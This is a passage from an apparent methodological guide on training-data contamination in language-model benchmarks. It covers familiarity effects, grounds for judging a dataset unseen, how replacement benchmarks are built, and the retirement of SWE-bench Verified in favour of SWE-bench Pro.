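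Practice can also change which model seems best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 with the same amount of computation, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After it, none of the three families was ahead.

The adjustment requires suitable practice questions and permission to fine-tune every model, which many developers of closed models do not give. Unlike an ordinary leaderboard score, the adjusted score indicates how good a model would be after practice. Someone who intends to use the model as it comes needs to know how good it is now.

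### Familiar novels, tables and tasks

Much of the evidence on familiar material comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken, so the scores below are outdated. The experiments are still useful because each tests the same model on familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task.

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) measured how well GPT-4 knew 571 works of fiction. They removed a character's name from short passages that contained no other names and asked the model to supply it. A person working only from the passages got none right. GPT-4 supplied 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but about 2% in novels from the English-speaking world outside Britain and the United States. For older books, its accuracy closely followed the number of copies on the web.

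Chang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 longer passages and asked when each book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books most familiar to it, and by 14.5 years for the 10% least familiar. When they asked how much time passes within a passage, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between more and less familiar books. A model that recognises a novel can recall its publication date, but it has to work out how much time passes in each passage separately.

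*OWL* (2025) later found a similar divide in how well models recall novels. The models had high recall of famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but almost none of less prominent works or of translations they had not seen.

Familiarity also raises scores when models make predictions from tables of data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty worked examples from a table and asked them to predict the outcome for another row, such as whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*. Five tables were well known and had been online since before 2021, while the other five were new or had not been freely available. The team then disguised the tables slightly by altering unimportant digits, blanking out names and relabelling columns. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on the well-known tables and did not change noticeably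 on the other five.

Changing only the digits and names in the *Titanic* table lowered GPT-4's score from 96% to 82%. On the original data, GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on three of the five well-known tables but on none of the new ones. Bordt and colleagues point out that without the new tables they might have concluded that GPT-4 often outperforms traditional methods.

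Some tasks are common in training text even when the test items are new. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 82% right for a shift of one place and 76% for three, but 2% for two. Shifts of one and three are among the most common on the web, and a shift of two is rare. GPT-4 also put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, which are both common for numbers, so reverse order is not harder in itself.

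Training for reasoning has since removed much of this gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words, but only 3% of the time from the second letters. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%. But o1 used far more tokens on second letters than on first letters, and on harder versions of other tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*, its accuracy again depended on how common the task was. A familiarity effect can therefore go unnoticed if the test is so easy that the model gets nearly everything right. Current models are much stronger than o1, so revealing the effect in them would take even harder tasks.

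### Why rewording removes some gains and not others

Whether a gain survives when someone rewords the test depends largely on what the model had learned.

In the MATH copies experiment, small models had stored long solutions word for word, and rewording removed the gain. Similarly, exact copies of MBPP items raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied items but only 2 on the rest. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy less than exact copies did on the duplicated items but more on the others, perhaps because a model that sees several solutions to one problem gains less from memorising any of them.

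A model can recall a short fact despite rewording, as it did with the link between a code and its value in LeakScale. A novel's publication date is a similar fact, which the model can recall from any passage of the novel that it recognises.

But changing the form of the question is riskier than changing its words. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to produce particular facts in six question formats during training. Once the model could produce a fact in one format, it often still couldn't produce it in another by the time the researchers expected. It could do so by then in 72% of cases when the other format was multiple choice, but in only 32% when it was sentence completion.

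The MuSR results show that a solution method still works even when the story changes. ZebraLogic is an exception. Paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and those that Spiesberger and colleagues also reordered and moved to new subjects lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The team tentatively attributes this to the teacher's solutions differing too much from the style of reasoning that the original puzzles need.

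If a model's score falls when only the wording of a test changes, the model probably relied on stored text. Changing the numbers so that the answer changes makes a memorised answer wrong. Neither change removes a gain from a learned method, so a model whose score holds up under both may still have had special practice.

### When such a gain is legitimate

Whether a gain from practice counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to show. A company that needs short Python functions has good reason to train its model on them, and a high MBPP score is then good evidence that the training worked. But that score is poor evidence of general reasoning, because the model may do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

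Spiesberger and colleagues consider the broader objection that developers may aim to include every common task in training, so a model's performance on anything else might not matter in practice. They reply that developers should then say so openly, and that even excellent performance on cases that fall between familiar examples may not amount to an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Much of this dispute depends on how closely the tasks people bring to a model resemble its training data, which a score on familiar problems cannot measure.

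One way to tell the cases apart is to decide before the test what practice should improve. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents that learn from experience, gives the agent five training tasks and five held-out tasks in each of 24 groups. If the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure directly, the agent might improve only by reusing a template, and if they had nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent cannot learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which parts of the held-out tasks the training should help with and what will be different. By this standard, the rise on HumanEval after practice on MBPP looks like ordinary learning of Python. The MuSR gain remains ambiguous until someone tests it against a related benchmark on which the model starts well above chance.

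A legitimate gain in score can still make a comparison between models unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers left such training open to everyone rather than banning it. Fine-tuning all models on the same practice data similarly gives each of them the chance to prepare. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the models needs a test whose format and subject matter none of the developers is likely to have trained their models on.

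## Grounds for believing that a dataset is unfamiliar

Few developers publish their training data, so evaluators who call a dataset unfamiliar usually have to base that claim on when it was written, who has had access to it and how far it has spread. Evaluators give six main grounds, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest when considered alone.

| Ground | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
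|---|---|---|
| Generated at test time | Exposure to the exact items, if the generator can produce enough of them | Practice on the same kind of item |
| Published after the training cut-off | Exposure to the published version | Older sources and drafts, a wrong date, later training |
| Newly written or invented | Recall of the answer from older text | Exposure after release, familiar subject or format |
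| Access restricted | Collection by ordinary web crawlers | Shared copies, published findings about the data |
| Little used | Exposure to a large number of copies | Exposure to a few copies |
| Licence discourages training | Use by developers who follow the licence | Use by everyone else |

### Published after the training cut-off

CoDa is a dataset of the typical colours of 521 objects, such as carrots and street lights. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, used it to test language models and considered whether the models had already been trained on it. CoDa was released in October 2021. The largest GPT-3 model they tested had training data up to June 2021, and the smaller ones up to October 2019. The web text used to train T5, a Google model, dated from April 2019. If these dates are right, all of these models' training data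 predates CoDa's release, so they were not trained on it. Evaluators should name the exact model version, because two models sold under the GPT-3 name had cut-offs 20 months apart.

The argument fails for PaLM, another Google model, because Google had not given a date for its training data and published its paper on PaLM after CoDa came out. Liu and colleagues point out instead that PaLM scored about the same as the largest GPT-3 model (64.9% and 63.1% when given five examples). That is weak evidence, because PaLM might have scored lower without exposure to CoDa, and an evaluator can't use the score itself to rule that out.

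Some researchers use the model's release date instead of its cut-off. *As If We've Met Before* (2025), a study of how to detect books in training data, treats books published after January 2023 as unseen by OpenAI models released earlier. This is safer than using a stated cut-off, because a model cannot have been trained on text written after its release, unless someone trains it further. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) studies a model called Comma and a second model, DFM Decoder, which was made by training Comma on another 30 billion tokens. About 20 billion of those came from a Danish collection, and Comma's cut-off does not apply to them.

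A benchmark's contents can also be much older than the benchmark itself. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. The date to compare with the model's training cut-off is when the items first became public.

*NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to look for earlier uses of a term. The team collected terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries had recently added. Since people use a word before dictionaries add it, the team counted Google results from before the collection period. They also asked a version of GPT-4 with an earlier cut-off to guess each term's meaning from its spelling. They then selected 300 terms for each of two yearly tests, choosing new words and phrases that were rare and hard to guess, along with common words that had acquired an unexpected meaning.

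More recent terms were not less familiar to the models, which averaged 57.7% on the 2022 test and 66.2% on the 2023 test when given no definitions. A later cut-off also did not mean that a model had learned every term from before it. Newer versions of Claude and GPT-4 were about 3.6 points more accurate than older versions on the 2022 terms but only 0.1 points more accurate on the 2023 terms, although the newer GPT-4 had a cut-off of December 2023, well into the second collection period. A date after the cut-off is therefore good evidence that a model has not seen an item, but models do not reliably know the items that predate their cut-off.

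### Access restricted by contract or privacy law

Medical records are the usual example of restricted data, because privacy law and data-use agreements limit who may hold them. In *Curated LLM*, Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a few rows from a table, asked it to invent more, filtered the results and trained ordinary statistical models on them. If GPT-4 had memorised the original table, it could have reproduced it instead of inventing new rows. To address this objection, they included four medical datasets that "require an authorization process to access", which they considered unlikely to be in the training data, along with three public ones.

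The scores below come from runs with 20 real rows. They are areas under the curve, which measure how well a model separates two classes, where 50 means random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | Access | Trained on the 20 real rows | Trained on GPT-4's filtered rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | Restricted | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CUTRACT | Restricted | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| MAGGIC | Restricted | 57.1 | 61.5 |
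| SEER | Restricted | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Compas | Public | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Drug | Public | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| Adult | Public | 77.5 | 71.5 |

The rows GPT-4 generated helped about as much on the four restricted datasets as on two of the public ones, and made results worse on Adult, a common teaching dataset. This supports the claim that the gains did not depend on memorised rows, if access to the four datasets was in fact restricted. A reader can check the restrictions by looking up each dataset's access page, finding out when the restriction began and searching data-sharing sites for copies.

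However, researchers often publish findings from restricted records, and a model can learn from those papers which patients are most at risk. When Seedat and colleagues removed the description of the task and the columns from the prompt for the Covid data, the score fell from 74 to 66. GPT-4 had apparently been using what it had learned about the disease. The method was designed to use such prior knowledge, but that knowledge would be a problem for an evaluator testing whether a model can find patterns in unfamiliar data.

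For tables, an evaluator can also test directly whether the model has memorised a dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, removed every row of one class from the examples in the prompt, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed rows. A method that learns only from the prompt should get none right, because the prompt no longer contains that label, and all eight standard methods scored zero. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, iris and breast cancer, and largely recovered them for two others.

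Garnelo and Czarnecki take this as direct evidence of memorisation and recommend such a probe for every evaluation of this kind. The probe may produce false alarms, though, because a model could guess a label it had not been shown simply because the removed rows look unlike the rest. In a two-class table, that guess would be correct. A low score is also only weak evidence that a table is unfamiliar, since a model may have been trained on the table without being able to reproduce its labels.

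Another option is to disguise the data. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes renaming the variables in public datasets, slightly changing the numbers and removing columns that could identify the source. The researchers then searched the models' responses for the names of the original datasets. This search would miss cases where a model recognised a table without naming it.

### A licence that discourages training

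A licence does not stop a web crawler, so it keeps a dataset out of training only if the model's developer checks licences and follows them. SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, relies partly on licensing as a reason to believe that models have not trained on its data.

Many evaluation datasets have licences that give developers no reason to exclude them from training data. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a reading test based on invented documents, has a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution, accompanied only by a request not to train on it. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, uses the same licence for most of its task families, though a few forbid commercial use. The paper lists fine-tuning language models among the dataset's expected uses.

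An open licence can make exposure more likely. Comma's developers trained it on openly licensed text, so a dataset that anyone may reuse would be a natural candidate for inclusion. A restrictive licence would make exposure less likely in that case, because the developers select by licence. Before treating a restrictive licence as evidence that a dataset is unfamiliar to a model, readers should check whether the model's developer states that it filters by licence, and whether other sites carry copies without the original terms.

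### Little used or little discussed

Some evaluators choose an obscure dataset because they expect popular ones to be better memorised. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested how well models turn questions into queries for Wikidata, a public database of facts. They wanted "a popular dataset and a dataset that is rarely used", both based on Wikidata, and chose QALD-9-plus, from a series that researchers have used for more than a decade, and MCWQ. They remark that such datasets are hard to find.

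Gashkov and colleagues tested 11 models on QALD-9-plus and MCWQ. Even when the prompt supplied every Wikidata identifier needed, the best score was 61% on QALD-9-plus and 15% on MCWQ. They suspected that MCWQ's clumsy wording was to blame, so they had GPT-4o rewrite 140 of its questions, but the best score was then 14%. They concluded that the low scores were due to the lack of memorisation.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. MCWQ questions often combine more conditions than those in QALD-9-plus, and they concentrate on history and film. Rewriting a question to read better does not remove any of its conditions. The team also replaced the Wikidata identifiers with random numbers, so that a model could no longer use what it remembered about them. Mistral-Large's score fell from 61% to 46% on QALD-9-plus, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 15% to 1% on MCWQ. If the fall measures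 reliance on memory, the models relied on it for the obscure MCWQ too, probably because they knew Wikidata itself rather than the benchmark.

Obscurity suggests that there are fewer copies of a dataset, and inflation generally grew with the number of copies in the pretraining experiments described earlier. This is a reason to expect less inflation, but it doesn't rule inflation out. A public file is available to crawlers even if nobody cites it, and an obscure dataset may also be a new version of a well-known one. MCWQ, for example, is a conversion of CFQ, an older benchmark built on a different database.

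*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) is more careful. Its benchmark consists of questions from preparation materials for standardised English tests, including practice exams, official guides and educational websites, "rather than one particular 'famous' test book". The researchers also rebuilt the tables and figures and removed traces of the books' formatting. Their stated aim was to make items less likely to appear on the web in exactly the same form, and they list possible overlap as a limitation. However, small changes of form may not help much, since models in the LeakScale experiments kept their gains when the tasks were reworded. Altered wording also makes the original copies harder to find by searching.

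*The Poisoned Chalice*, a competition in detecting which files a code model had trained on, needed code that the model had "definitely not" seen. According to *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026), the organisers took this code from The Heap, a lesser-known collection. They chose it because its makers had already removed files that also occur in The Stack v2, a much larger collection that includes the competition's "seen" examples. The organisers also filtered out near-duplicates.

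Filtering a dataset against a named collection gives a far better reason to believe it is unfamiliar than obscurity does, because a reader can check the dataset against that collection. The filter covers only the data it was compared with. It would miss a file that solves the same problem with different code, or one that reached the model from another source.

Searching the training data itself is the best check, but it is possible for only a few models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* notes that the search requires complete, public training data, which rules out closed models and most models with public weights. Even where the data is public, making it searchable can take a lot of computing. Building an index of Olmo 3's pretraining data took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage. Looking up a benchmark in a finished index takes much less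 work.

### Newly written or about invented things

An item written from scratch cannot be in older training data, but its subject and answer can be. Inventing the subject avoids this problem. For *RepLiQA*, hired writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events. One describes a ransomware attack on a fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions per document, most of which can be answered only from that document.

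Monteiro and colleagues compared the RepLiQA results with those on TriviaQA, an older test whose documents come from Wikipedia and the web. All the models did worse on RepLiQA, and one, Command R+, found only half as much of the correct answers as it had on TriviaQA. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the gap alone does not measure memorisation. The team learned more by asking the questions without the documents. This hardly lowered the TriviaQA scores, so the models had not needed the documents. Any evaluator can repeat this check on a reading test, and if a model answers well without the text, the test does not show that it can read.

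Invented content keeps a dataset unfamiliar to models only until the dataset spreads. *RepLiQA* has five parts, with release dates from June 2024 to June 2025, and its creators described this staggered release as "merely delaying" the risk of a leak. They counted the first part as possibly leaked from May 2024, before its release, because they had sent it to outside companies to run the models.

Two parts were due in April and June 2025, between the two cut-off dates that Anthropic gives for Claude Haiku 4.5, so its training data could include them. If all five parts came out on schedule, they could all be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

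Most new tests are about real things, so a model may know their source material well even if it has not seen the questions. In ANLI, people wrote statements about existing passages, and the model decides whether each statement follows from its passage. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that a search of OLMo 2's pretraining data for matching runs of 13 words found a large part of ANLI's source texts but rarely the test entries themselves. ANLI also scored high on a measure meant to detect training text, which the paper attributes to ANLI's Wikipedia passages. Searching the pretraining data only for a test's questions would not reveal that its source material is familiar.

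*LegalBench* makes the record unusually easy to check. Guha and colleagues sort its 36 task families by whether they had been online:

| Status in August 2023 | Task families |
|---|---|
| Published earlier as part of other work | 9 |
| Created for *LegalBench* but already online | 9 |
| Created for *LegalBench* and not yet released | 18 |

An evaluator could use this table to compare a model's scores on released and unreleased tasks. However, three of the previously published task families account for 86 of the 162 tasks, so a simple average over all tasks mostly reflects material that was already available. Many of the other tasks use court opinions, contracts and company disclosures that were also public. The table is also out of date, because the benchmark's release put the unreleased tasks online.

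New wording on old data is a weaker version of this ground. *SC-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in cell biology, uses data that some of the tested models had trained on. The researchers argue that these models had never seen the new task descriptions. Two of these models also identified cell types accurately in words very different from those of the reference answers, which the researchers take as a sign of knowledge rather than memory. But a model can remember which cell type a profile belongs to and still phrase the answer differently.

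### Generated at test time

A program that writes new items for each test run can rule out earlier exposure to them, but only if it can produce far more items than a model could have seen. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have seen every such multiplication problem in training. But there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new. A reader can check this by inspecting the program, counting the items it can produce and rerunning it with a different random seed.

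Evaluators can also generate new items from old data. Garnelo and Czarnecki multiplied the columns of 31 datasets by random numbers and added up the results to make new columns. This kept much of the information needed to classify the rows but changed every value, so a model could not match a row to one it had memorised.

A model may still have been trained on the same type of problem. *Measuring what Matters* recommends procedurally generated tasks to keep benchmarks current, but a developer who has the program that generates the tasks can produce as many training examples as it likes. Keeping the program private reduces this risk, though a developer can still train a model on a familiar type of puzzle without it.

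Items written by a language model are less certain to be new than items generated from a formula, because the model may repeat something from its training data. *Measuring what Matters* therefore advises checking for contamination when a model has produced the items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a check on generated multiple-choice questions about machine learning and finance. The researchers hid one wrong answer option and asked three models to supply its exact wording. Nothing in a question determines the wording of a wrong option, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen it before. The models succeeded much less often on the new questions than on three existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't exact copies, but the check can't detect an old problem with new answer options.

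### When an unfamiliar dataset tests something else

An obscure dataset usually differs from a famous one in more than familiarity. It may be harder, use a specialist vocabulary or have an awkward format, and any of these could cause a low score.

In the experiment with the randomly mixed columns, Claude's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the eight standard methods held steady or improved. With about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class. Garnelo and Czarnecki showed that Claude could find and copy the right column from a table of up to 60, so the problem was not in reading the table. An evaluator who replaced Iris, which has four columns, with an obscure 30-column table might see a large drop in accuracy and blame lost memorisation, when much of the drop would have come from the extra columns.

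The best way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to vary only the familiarity. In *NewTerm*, Deng and colleagues asked each question with and without a definition of its new term, and accuracy averaged 25.6 points lower without the definition. Because the questions were otherwise the same, differences in their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The gap overstates how much trouble new words cause in general, however, because the team chose terms whose meanings were hard to guess.

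Where no such pair is possible, *Measuring what Matters* suggests testing the side skills separately. If a reasoning test requires knowledge of shipping law, the evaluator can first ask about the law alone. If a test requires a strict output format, the evaluator can measure how often the model gets the format wrong. If a model fails these simpler tests, its low score on the full test is not evidence that it reasons badly or that its score on a standard benchmark was inflated.

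### What a sound justification states

Each ground rules out only some of the ways a model could have seen a dataset in training, so an evaluator can make a stronger case by combining them. Invented documents written after the cut-off and never published are safer than documents with only one of these properties. But two grounds that depend on the same fact add little to each other. For example, a dataset's obscurity and the lack of search results for it may both reflect how rarely people mention it.

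A justification should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the reasoning for another model. It needs:

- the exact model version, its training-data date and the source of that date, including any later training the developer has disclosed
- the dates when people wrote and first published the items, and the dates of the material they are based on
- who has had access, under what terms, and which outside companies have received the items during earlier tests
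- where and when the evaluator searched for public copies, with what search terms, and whether the search covered source texts and older versions
- the exposure that could still have occurred, and how it would affect the reading of the score.

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model whose training data ends in March 2026, according to its developer. The hospital's staff wrote 400 questions in May 2026, based on treatment guidelines that have been online since 2019. Four people have had access to the questions, and nobody has sent them to an outside company before. In June the staff searched the web for a distinctive phrase from each question and found no copies, although they found the guidelines on many sites.

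The hospital can reasonably say that the model has not seen these questions, but the model may have seen the answers, because the guidelines are probably in the training data and some of the questions may resemble old exam questions. That exposure is acceptable if the hospital wants to know whether the model can apply published guidelines. Testing whether the model can work out a treatment that no guideline covers would require different questions.

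## Preparing a replacement dataset, and what happened with SWE-bench

A standard benchmark comes with written items, checked answers and a widely used scorer. An evaluator who replaces it with an unfamiliar dataset has to redo that work. Mistakes in it often cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and the resulting low score looks much like the drop the evaluator expects when a model can no longer rely on memory.

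Most of the examples here come from SWE-bench and its successors, which test models on software engineering. Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem reported in an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch is then checked with tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the others check that the patch has not broken anything else. The tests and the reference solution come from the programmers who fixed the original problem.

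### Rights, cleaning and duplicates

An evaluator needs permission to use the material, and the terms determine who else can check the result. For SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI took some tasks from open-source projects and bought other codebases from startups. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report scores on the purchased code in *SWE-Bench Pro* but cannot release the code for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether those tasks are fair. A benchmark built on licensed code may also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test with only ten tasks on real companies' private production code, so one faulty task could change a model's score by 10 points.

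Raw material also includes trivial tasks. Deng and colleagues report that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, need only one or two lines changed. For SWE-bench Pro, they discarded trivial fixes of up to about ten lines. They also took at most 100 tasks from any codebase, because a model that knew one project well could otherwise have an advantage on much of the test.

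Duplicates within a dataset make the evaluator count the same success or failure twice, and duplicates of tasks in older benchmarks can bring back the exposure the evaluator wanted to avoid. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared their 100 new coding tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. They matched code versions and task identifiers, measured the similarity of the wording and code, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, though a minority of tasks involved the same component as a public task.

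### Turning records into answerable items

Deng and colleagues built each of Pro's tasks from two consecutive saved versions of a codebase. The changes to the test files between the two versions became the tests, and the remaining changes became the reference solution. The notes that programmers leave with such changes are often incomplete or missing, and the discussion may depend on screenshots and links, so people rewrote each record as a problem statement and added a list of requirements. They also supplied the names of any new functions that the tests called.

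With the added information, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, they solved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, although some of it may come from the difficulty of working out what a short description asks for. An evaluator who had left out this information would have seen very low scores on unfamiliar code and could easily have blamed the loss of memorised answers.

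Adding too much information causes a different problem. The people who wrote the requirements for SWE-bench Pro based them on the tests, so the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how well a model resolves ambiguity.

Coding tasks also need a working environment, because even a correct patch fails if a component is missing. For each Pro task, engineers built a container, which packages the code with everything needed to run it. They also ran the reference solution several times and removed tasks whose tests passed only sometimes. Some faults still appeared later. According to the notes in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's code repository, the company removed outdated tests in February 2026, including some that even a correct patch would have failed from January because they required the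 year to be 2025.

Running the finished benchmark also takes a lot of storage and computing time. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the containers for the 731 public tasks took up 2.3 terabytes. Each task had 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes for the model's attempt, so one pass through the test could take up to about 1,200 hours of running time, spread over many machines.

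### Labels and scorers

In most datasets someone has to label the correct answers, and a wrong label makes a correct answer count as a failure. In SWE-bench the tests take the place of labels, so people have to judge whether the tests are fair. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, but the reviewers missed many faulty tests. They did 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept. If each review took half an hour, the work would take about 2,550 hours, well over a year for one full-time engineer.

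Widely used scoring software can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the MATH experiments described earlier with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, and found that it marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions correct. They worked with the tool's developers to raise this to 100%, and warn that scores produced before 23 August 2025 with one of the tool's versions of MATH may be wrong.

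If a scorer rejects 30% of correct answers at random, a model that solves 80% of the problems will score 56%. The rejections are unlikely to be random, because they depend on how each model writes its answers, so they could also change which model ranks higher. An evaluator comparing an old benchmark with a new one has to check both scorers, because an overly strict scorer creates a false drop in score if it is used on the new test and can hide a real drop if it is used on the old one.

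An evaluator can easily check the scorer by giving it the reference solutions, which should score 100%, and some empty answers, which should score 0%. This check can't detect a test that accepts the reference solution but rejects every other correct one, so the evaluator also needs several correct solutions that differ from the reference.

### Prompts, limits and human performance

Scores also depend on the prompt, on how many steps a model may take and on the scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Deng and colleagues first limited each attempt at a Pro task to 50 steps and $2. Scale Labs' page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, also lists runs with no cost limit and up to 250 steps. Loosening the limits raised GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 17.6% to 42.7%, which put Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of GPT-5.

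CAIS found similar differences between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% of Pro's public tasks through a plain command line and 52.1% through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A 15-point drop between an old test and a new one could therefore come entirely from a change of scaffold. The evaluator should run both tests with the same settings. Any prompt adjustments should be made on a separate split, because adjusting the prompt on the scored items raises the score on those items in particular.

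Measuring human performance shows whether people can do the tasks with the information the model gets. This is time-consuming for long tasks. Deng and colleagues say that Pro's tasks may take a professional hours to days. At one working day each, one engineer would need about three years to attempt all 731 once. A reference solution is evidence that a task is possible and takes less effort to obtain, but its author knew the project and often took part in the discussion that the task leaves out. If an outside engineer fails a hidden test because the description lacks a detail, that exposes a fault that the reference solution cannot.

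### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

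OpenAI first saw signs of exposure in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1.

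OpenAI then built an automatic probe for contamination. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the identifier, the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns in which to vary its prompts and strategy. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A further judge checked the strong cases for whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

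All three models reproduced a reference patch or exact details of a problem statement for some tasks. The published examples differ in how much they prove:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a task description about Django's login code. It named the file and function, and reproduced the new condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier of a task from the astronomy library Astropy and a short description of the change. It quoted a comment and the code below it word for word.
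- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of another Django task. It described the problem, a flaw in how Django checks usernames, and wrote out the corrected pattern.

The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it appears because the lines Claude quoted were ones the fix removed, so any model attempting the task would receive them in the old code. GPT-5.2's lines came from the fix itself, but they would also appear in later copies of Django, so the model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark or the original discussion. Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence because nothing in the prompt mentioned usernames.

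A model can learn a fix from the benchmark or from a later release of the same software. The source makes little difference to its score but matters a great deal to anyone building a replacement, because keeping the benchmark's files out of the training data would not prevent exposure through later releases. OpenAI's probe shows that exposure happened but not how much it inflated scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks that each model could reproduce.

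### The audit of 138 difficult tasks

OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to have serious faults in the tests or the description:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never gives |
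| Tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, and the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Even capable models fail faulty tasks, so these are overrepresented in that group, and the rate among the other 362 tasks is probably much lower. The 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Faulty tests could therefore explain much of the slowdown.

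The flaws found in the audit can also favour models that have seen the fix. A model that has never seen it may write a working function and still fail because the function's name differs from the one the tests require. A model that remembers the fix can use the required name. OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it for this reason, but does not give the size of the effect.

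### SWE-bench Pro as the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on Pro until better tests were available. Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source codebases | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source codebases | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

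The open-source codebases have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates a legal barrier to training commercial models on the code. For the commercial codebases, they rely on the code never having been public.

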